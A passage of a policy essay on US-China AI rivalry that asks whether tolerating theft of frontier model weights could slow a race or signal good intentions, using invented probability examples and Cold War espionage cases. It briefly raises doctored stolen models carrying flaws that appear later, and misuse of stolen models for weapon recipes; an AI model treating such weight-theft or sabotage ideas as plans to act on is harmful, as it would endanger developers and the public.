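During the May visit, Trump told the Fox News journalist Bret Baier that he hadn't yet approved $12 billion of weapons for Taiwan. He called the delay "a very good negotiating chip" and said that it depends on China, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). If he thinks of shelved sanctions in the same way, he is keeping them as a threat for later.

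### Can a divided government signal anything?

In 2026 a Chinese official could hear the president joking about spies, the NSA accusing Chinese companies by name, and two House committees calling for punishment, all within about ten weeks. The official could count all of this as evidence. Suppose a benign United States would have a president this mild with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.4, while agencies would be this harsh with probability 0.6 under a benign government and 0.9 under a hostile one. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the two messages are assumed to be independent. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and two-thirds, which cancel, so an official who began at 40% stays at 40%.

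Real officials will probably not count every message. Suppose two of them start at 40% and hear the same messages. The one who thinks that only the president matters would rise to 50%, while the one who regards Trump as a passing oddity and the agencies as the permanent government would drop to 31%. A divided American government therefore gives each faction in Beijing evidence to quote, and experiments on reassurance suggest that people already tend to believe the evidence that suits them.

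Division within the government can make some messages more informative, though. When officials draw up sanctions and the president stops them, observers learn that he was willing to overrule his own government, which they couldn't have learned from silence. The chip rule went ahead in the same week that he called Xi his friend, so he either approved of it or didn't care enough to stop it.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame divisions inside the administration for the latest restrictions, and that this gives them a reason to look after their relationship with President Trump. They can do that without deciding whether the United States is benign, as long as they think Trump is easier to deal with than the people around him.

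Even if Chinese leaders trusted Trump completely, they could rely on his assurances only until he leaves office in January 2029. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would get along while both men were running them. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects trouble sooner, when a new Congress sits in January 2027 with Democrats who want stricter chip controls. If AI gives the United States a decisive advantage in the 2030s, a different president will decide how to use it.

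Trump's tolerance of spying doesn't show Beijing what it needs to know, which is how the United States would behave once it was far ahead. His remarks on that subject were less reassuring. He told Baier that America was leading China "by a lot" and that competitors find it hard to agree on guardrails, though he wanted some. He also began a sentence about whoever wins the AI race, but broke off to say it would be the United States, without saying what the winner would do.

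## Can a state reassure a rival by letting its weights be stolen?

Tolerated leakage is theft that the owner could have prevented but knowingly allowed. Its defenders are mostly people who argue about AI safety on online forums. They think that if rivals can copy each other's best models, winning the race to superintelligence is worth less and losing it is less dangerous, so both sides have less reason to rush. Tolerated leakage also looks easier to arrange than a gift of the weights, because it doesn't require a president's signature.

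No government seems to have tried to reassure a rival by letting it steal AI model weights. Doing so might well slow a race in some circumstances, but it is a poor way to convince anyone of the owner's good intentions.

### Why leaky weights might slow a race

*Hot Take*, a forum post arguing that better security at AI companies could make things worse, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it was trained, nobody would gain an advantage by paying for the training, so only a philanthropist would do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to race. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security moves it closer to the second extreme.

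In an invented example, a state that has superintelligence to itself gets 100, a state without it gets 0, and if both have it they get 50 each. Racing lowers a state's total by 12 and raises its chance of being first by 30 percentage points. Let *s* be the probability that the loser steals a usable copy in time. Winning is then worth 100 − 50*s* and losing is worth 50*s*, a difference of 100 − 100*s*. A state benefits from racing if 0.3 × (100 − 100*s*) is more than 12, which is true whenever *s* is below 60%. If theft is impossible, the better chance of winning is worth 30, so racing leaves the state better off by 18. If theft succeeds 70% of the time, that chance is worth only 9, so racing leaves the state worse off by 3.

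*Hot Take* also raises an objection to its own argument. Security at the leading companies is already bad enough for governments to steal their models, so by this reasoning nobody should be investing much, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The post doesn't explain this. One likely answer is that investors care about customers, and a foreign spy agency that stole a model but had few spare chips to run it couldn't serve many of them. If so, companies would keep racing for commercial reasons even after their governments had lost interest in winning.

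The assumption of equal shares of 50 also favors the argument. A thief with far fewer chips might get only 20 from its copy, leaving the winner with 80. The difference between winning and losing is then 100 − 40*s*, and even if theft always succeeds, racing gains 18 and is still worthwhile. A copy is also no use to the loser if the winner has already made its lead permanent.

A state that lets a rival steal its weights through lax security can't choose who else steals them. Critics on the forums point out that a weak state or a rich terrorist group might need only brief access to a model to extract the recipe for a biological weapon. Defenders reply that doing anything dangerous with a stolen model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to hide. That may be true of automating research, but asking for a recipe takes very little computing. *Hot Take*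 concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

Letting weights leak should appeal most to someone who thinks that AI is unlikely to escape human control, that one government or clique is quite likely to use it to seize power, and that a small lead isn't decisive. Someone who thinks a few months' lead could decide everything should worry more about the frantic race that may follow a theft.

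### Less to fear, but no more trust

The argument so far is only about power. In the numerical example, neither state's opinion of the other affects the result. Two governments certain of each other's hostility would still stop racing once theft succeeded 70% of the time. This is the idea's main attraction for people who have given up on trust between Washington and Beijing.

However, the calm lasts only as long as the leak. If the owner fixes its security, *s* falls to zero and racing becomes worthwhile again. The rival has learned nothing in the meantime that would make it hold back. A rival that had come to believe in the owner's good intentions might have stayed calm after the leak stopped.

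A tolerated leak could also change the rival's beliefs, but only if the rival knows that the owner chose to allow it. In an earlier example, a gift reduced the rival's expected loss by more than a theft of the same file did, because the gift was also evidence of good intentions. Tolerating a leak is a choice too, so in principle it could reduce the expected loss by as much as a gift does.

### How would the rival know?

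Suppose a benign owner knowingly lets a theft through with probability 0.2 and a hostile one with probability 0.04. The ratio is 5, as it was for the open offer of weights earlier. Owners that try to stop a theft sometimes fail, at the same rate for both types. The rival starts out 40% confident that the owner is benign, and it sees only that its hackers got the file.

| Chance that theft succeeds when the owner tries to stop it | Chance of a successful theft if benign | Chance of a successful theft if hostile | Rival's belief afterwards |
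|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.208 | 0.050 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.440 | 0.328 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.920 | 0.904 | 40% |

A rival that knew the owner had allowed the theft would raise its estimate to 77%. If the owner's security is excellent, the rival's estimate rises nearly as high without that knowledge, because hardly anyone could steal the weights without help. If the security is poor, the rival learns almost nothing from the theft, because the thieves would probably have succeeded anyway.

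The leading American developers have weak defences against state hackers, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. If the American government wanted a rival to notice that it was tolerating theft, it would therefore have to spend years making the companies nearly impregnable and then leave a gap on purpose. During those years the rival would see the United States locking up its models, which is what it fears from a state that means to dominate.

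The owner also has strong reasons to hide its choice from everybody except the rival. An American president who let China copy a frontier model would have given away a company's most valuable property, and Congress and the company's shareholders would want to know why. Allies might ask why they had been refused what China was allowed to take. Soviet atomic spying hurt Truman politically even though he had never agreed to it.

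If the theft becomes public, the owner will have to act like a victim. It will denounce the thieves, order an investigation and perhaps prosecute an engineer. Most of the officials involved will be sincere, because they won't know that anyone permitted the theft. The thief will see the same response it would have seen if the owner had been careless, and the more convincing that response is at home, the less reason the thief has to suspect that the owner allowed the theft.

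### Could a private message settle it?

The owner could tell the rival's leader in confidence that it had let the theft happen. If it says so after the theft, the claim is very weak evidence. A real victim might say the same thing, since it would much rather look generous than incompetent.

A message sent beforehand could be more convincing, if it contained something that only an owner in control of the theft could know. The owner might say that a server which had always resisted attack would accept a certain password for one hour next Tuesday. It might add the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. If Tuesday went as promised, the rival could be fairly sure that somebody in authority had arranged it. (The fingerprint proves that the rival got the file the owner described. It doesn't prove that the file is the owner's best model,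 or an honest one.)

By that point the two governments have arranged a secret gift, and calling it a theft only helps with the public. The gift might still reassure the rival, but its secrecy means the rival now holds evidence that could end the career of the owner state's leader. Theorists of covert signalling would take this risk as a sign that the leader is serious. It does show that he means what he says about the theft, but it doesn't show what he wants, because a benign leader and a hostile one could both lose office over it. A hostile leader might dislike giving a rival such a hold over him, or he might think that a scandal won't matter much once he has decisive power. For evidence of what he wants, the rival has to look at how much of its lead the owner state gave up, just as it would with an open gift.

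The understanding would also be fragile. The rival could publish the message if relations worsened, and an owner that foresaw this would hesitate to send it. A later president might not know about the arrangement, or might refuse to honor it.

Even if the theft went smoothly, the rival's intelligence officers would wonder why a competent adversary had made it so easy. Soviet officers wondered the same about some of their best spies.

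### The spies who seemed too good

Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross became Soviet agents after studying at Cambridge, and during the Second World War they worked in or near the centre of British intelligence and diplomacy. They sent Moscow thousands of documents. *Triplex* (West and Tsarev, 2009), a collection of translated papers from the Soviet archives, reports that the five chose what to take and accepted no direction about it. Their controllers found it hard to believe that they could be so lucky.

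In 1942 the Soviet service gave Philby's whole file to Elena Modrzhinskaya, an officer who had never dealt with him, and asked her to evaluate it. A 2007 essay in The New York Review of Books sets out her case, drawing on the Russian author Genrikh Borovik. She first asked whether British intelligence could be run by such fools that nobody had noticed the leak. She also observed that all of Philby's Soviet controllers had either defected or been shot as German or Polish spies.

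The decisive evidence was a telegram from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin to Tokyo, which the British had intercepted and Philby had copied. Moscow already had the text from another source, and Philby's version lacked the last paragraph, in which the ambassador suggested that Hitler might soon seek a separate peace with Stalin. Philby explained that bad radio reception had garbled the ending. His superiors didn't believe him and accepted Modrzhinskaya's conclusion that Philby, Burgess, Blunt and Cairncross were British plants, and that Maclean was a genuine agent whom the others were manipulating.

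She was completely wrong, but her reasoning wasn't stupid. An analyst might start with a 20% suspicion that the group is a deception. The analyst thinks there is only a 5% chance that real spies would get so much for so long without being caught, and a 50% chance that a staged group would look this successful. The likelihood ratio in favour of deception is then 10, which raises the suspicion from 20% to 71%. Every further batch of excellent documents could push it higher. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes the writer Ben Macintyre, who likewise says that the quality, quantity and consistency of the material made it suspect.

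Gaps could look suspicious as well. One Soviet report that West and Tsarev reprint, on British surveillance of foreign embassies, ends by pointing out that neither Blunt nor any other source had supplied serious material on British operations against Soviet offices in London. Each gap, like the garbled telegram, could be explained innocently, but an analyst who already suspected a trick had little reason to prefer that explanation.

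Moscow still kept in touch with the spies. As Borovik reconstructs it, the officers in charge feared they might be shot for discarding four devoted agents if Modrzhinskaya was wrong. They also reasoned that even plants would have to hand over some real secrets to be believed. So they pretended to trust the group and kept collecting its intelligence.

This account of the suspicion rests on limited evidence. The Moscow Times' *New Book Explodes Philby Myth* reports that Borovik saw only one of the 18 volumes of the Philby files, dictating from it into a tape recorder over five or six sessions. Sources also disagree about how long the doubts lasted. Spartacus Educational says that Moscow distrusted most of the information until 1943, and West and Tsarev say that the analysts eventually decided it was authentic. The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the doubts never wholly went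 away, because ambitious new officers kept opening the file and wondering.

Believing the documents did not make the British look friendlier, either. In April 1943 Modrzhinskaya herself wrote a long report on British intelligence work against the Soviet Union, which West and Tsarev describe as based largely on the Cambridge spies' material. She described a 1941 British plan to destroy the Baku oilfields, presumably to keep the oil from Germany, using sabotage if Moscow refused to cooperate. She also summarised a British paper from February 1943 that praised the Red Army's numbers, supplies and morale, and considered what might happen if Germany collapsed. She thought the whole paper showed a fear of Soviet success.

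A Chinese analyst who examined a suspiciously easy theft of American weights could reason as Modrzhinskaya did. The analyst knows that the United States has formidable intelligence agencies and that its AI companies are among its most valuable assets, and so might doubt that they would leave the file unguarded. Public reports of the companies' poor security make an easy theft believable. But if the owner improved its security so that only a deliberate gap would let anyone in, as the table above recommends, the gap would look like bait.

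### A thief that the owner was feeding

The Americans once baited a Soviet collection effort. In 1970 the KGB set up a new branch to acquire Western technology, with an operating arm called Line X. From 1981 French intelligence had a source inside the branch, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell. He supplied 4,000 KGB documents, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). President Mitterrand told Reagan about him that summer. The documents showed that Line X had obtained between two thirds and three quarters of what it had been asked to find. They also showed what it still wanted.

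In January 1982 Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply altered versions of some items on the Soviet shopping list, which would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored computer chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

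It is reasonably well established that the United States ran such an operation. Weiss took part in it, wrote about it for the CIA's own journal, and noted that *Aviation Week* had already reported it. The damage it did is harder to judge, since he had every reason to be proud of the operation. In a column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried, a former White House colleague of his made the most famous claim, that the sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Weiss mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion, and the claim remains disputed.

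Weiss expected the operation to succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then question or reject everything Line X had collected, including the genuine items. For anyone considering tolerated leakage, this is the most important part of his account. He also says the Soviets never detected the operation. If so, Farewell can't explain any Soviet suspicion at the time. But the story has been public for decades, and a Chinese officer can read on the CIA's website how the United States once treated people who stole its technology.

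In 1985 even an ally, the French president Mitterrand, began to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant all along, meant to test whether France would share the documents. He dismissed the head of French counter-intelligence over it, even though the service's link with Vetrov went back some time. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes how a Frenchman named Prévost, who worked with the service, had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Weiss calls Mitterrand's suspicion mistaken.

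Fear of bait also weakens the part of the argument that was supposed to work without trust, because a leak reduces the rival's fear of losing only if the rival is willing to use what it steals. Stolen weights are easy to run and test, but passing a test today doesn't rule out a flaw meant to appear later, as with the Soviet chips. A careful rival might keep the model away from its power stations and weapons, or refuse to let it write code for its successor. In the numerical example, a 70% chance of successful theft was enough to stop the race. If each side expects half of all stolen copies to be unusable, the effective success rate falls to 35%. Racing then gains 19.5 for a cost of 12, so both sides race.

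### The locks that Washington wanted Moscow to have

The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, but it did not leave the technology for spies to steal. These locks keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code, which guards against terrorists with a stolen bomb and officers who might act on their own. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

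The United States also shared the technology with Moscow to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). It is unclear how much engineering detail accompanied the idea, because very little about the locks has become public. But Washington acted deliberately and under its own name, so the Soviets didn't have to guess whether the transfer had been approved.

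Soviet officials could also see why the Americans were sharing the locks. An unauthorised Soviet launch might have destroyed American cities, so the United States had a selfish reason to want good locks on Soviet missiles, and it was fitting them to its own weapons. A lock wouldn't help either side win a war. Soviet officials therefore did not need to believe in American goodwill, because the locks were useful to both sides anyway. If a benign United States would have shared the locks with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.5, an official who thought there was a 40% chance that American intentions were good would have raised that estimate to only 44% after the locks were shared.

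RAND thinks previous contact between the two countries' specialists was also an important reason the sharing worked, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it there too. American officials also worried that better control over its weapons might encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

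It would be hard to find a piece of AI as harmless to share as a lock. RAND points out that techniques for making a model safer often make it more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values, and a test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack better. RAND suggests that the United States might do better to discuss subjects such as incident reporting, where China already has practical experience. Unlike a lock, a frontier model's weights consist almost entirely of capability, so a rival that realized it had been allowed to take them would have good reason to look for a hidden motive.

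### What can an owner still offer after a theft?

After an ordinary theft, an owner that wants to reassure the thief might start by announcing that it won't object to the thief using the model, or even by granting a licence. The owner can no longer get the copy back, and approving its use would cause the owner some embarrassment at home but very little other harm.

A gesture that requires so little sacrifice is weak evidence of benign intentions. Take the earlier example of a frightened rival, with peace worth 10 to both types of owner, domination worth another 50 to a hostile one, and a 20% chance of a strike. Suppose the theft has cut the hostile owner's expected gain from domination from 50 to 40. If it does nothing, it can expect 80% of 50 (10 for peace plus 40 for domination), which is 40. If approving the copy would reassure the rival, the hostile owner gets the full 50, so it approves.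 A benign owner also approves, since that raises its payoff from 8 to 10. The thief learns nothing from the approval because it knows both types would give it.

Suppose the owner also offers its next model, and that sharing it would halve the hostile owner's remaining prospects. A hostile owner would get 10 + 20 = 30 by sharing and 40 by refusing, so it refuses. A benign owner still shares if it loses less than 2 in security. The offer meets Kydd's condition for a costly signal, because only a benign owner is willing to make it. With these numbers, the new model has to cut the hostile owner's remaining prospects by more than a quarter, so a slightly improved version of the stolen model is not enough.

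Computing power might be worth more to the thief than another model, because a shortage of chips often limits its use of the first. The owner could let the thief's companies rent capacity in its data centres, but it could cut them off at any time and might watch what they ran until then. A hostile owner might willingly rent out chips on those terms for a year or two. Selling chips outright is better evidence of good intentions because it is harder to reverse, though it leaves a benign owner more exposed. American policy was moving the other way in November 2026.

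Inspection rights look more promising. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has the most to lose if their inspectors can see how it uses its chips. A benign state mainly risks losing secrets, and inspectors can't give away the design of a model that their government has already copied. The theft may therefore make inspections less risky for a benign state while leaving a hostile one with just as much to hide. The benign state would still have to protect its next model, and persuading its legislature to admit inspectors from the country that had just stolen the weights would be very difficult.

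As a smaller first step, the owner could give the thief its own test results for the stolen model, including the flaws it knows about. The thief could check these against its copy. Honest test results reveal little about intentions, because a hostile owner could share them too, but sharing them would give the two sides' specialists some practice in believing each other. RAND found this sort of contact useful in the case of the nuclear locks.

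Any new offer could also look like a reward for stealing. One way to avoid this is to ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and promise not to build a bomb. About 40 countries could build one and only nine have, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances and other factors.

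Paying the laggard to stay out of the race doesn't work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't agree to the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep the deal. Neither side has to think the other benign, and Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive even when neither can monitor the other perfectly.

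When the rewards for coming first are high, however, the bargain is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard too far behind can't threaten the leader with a race, so the leader has no need to offer it anything. A theft could suddenly bring a distant rival close enough to be worth bargaining with, or a near one so close that it would rather try to win.
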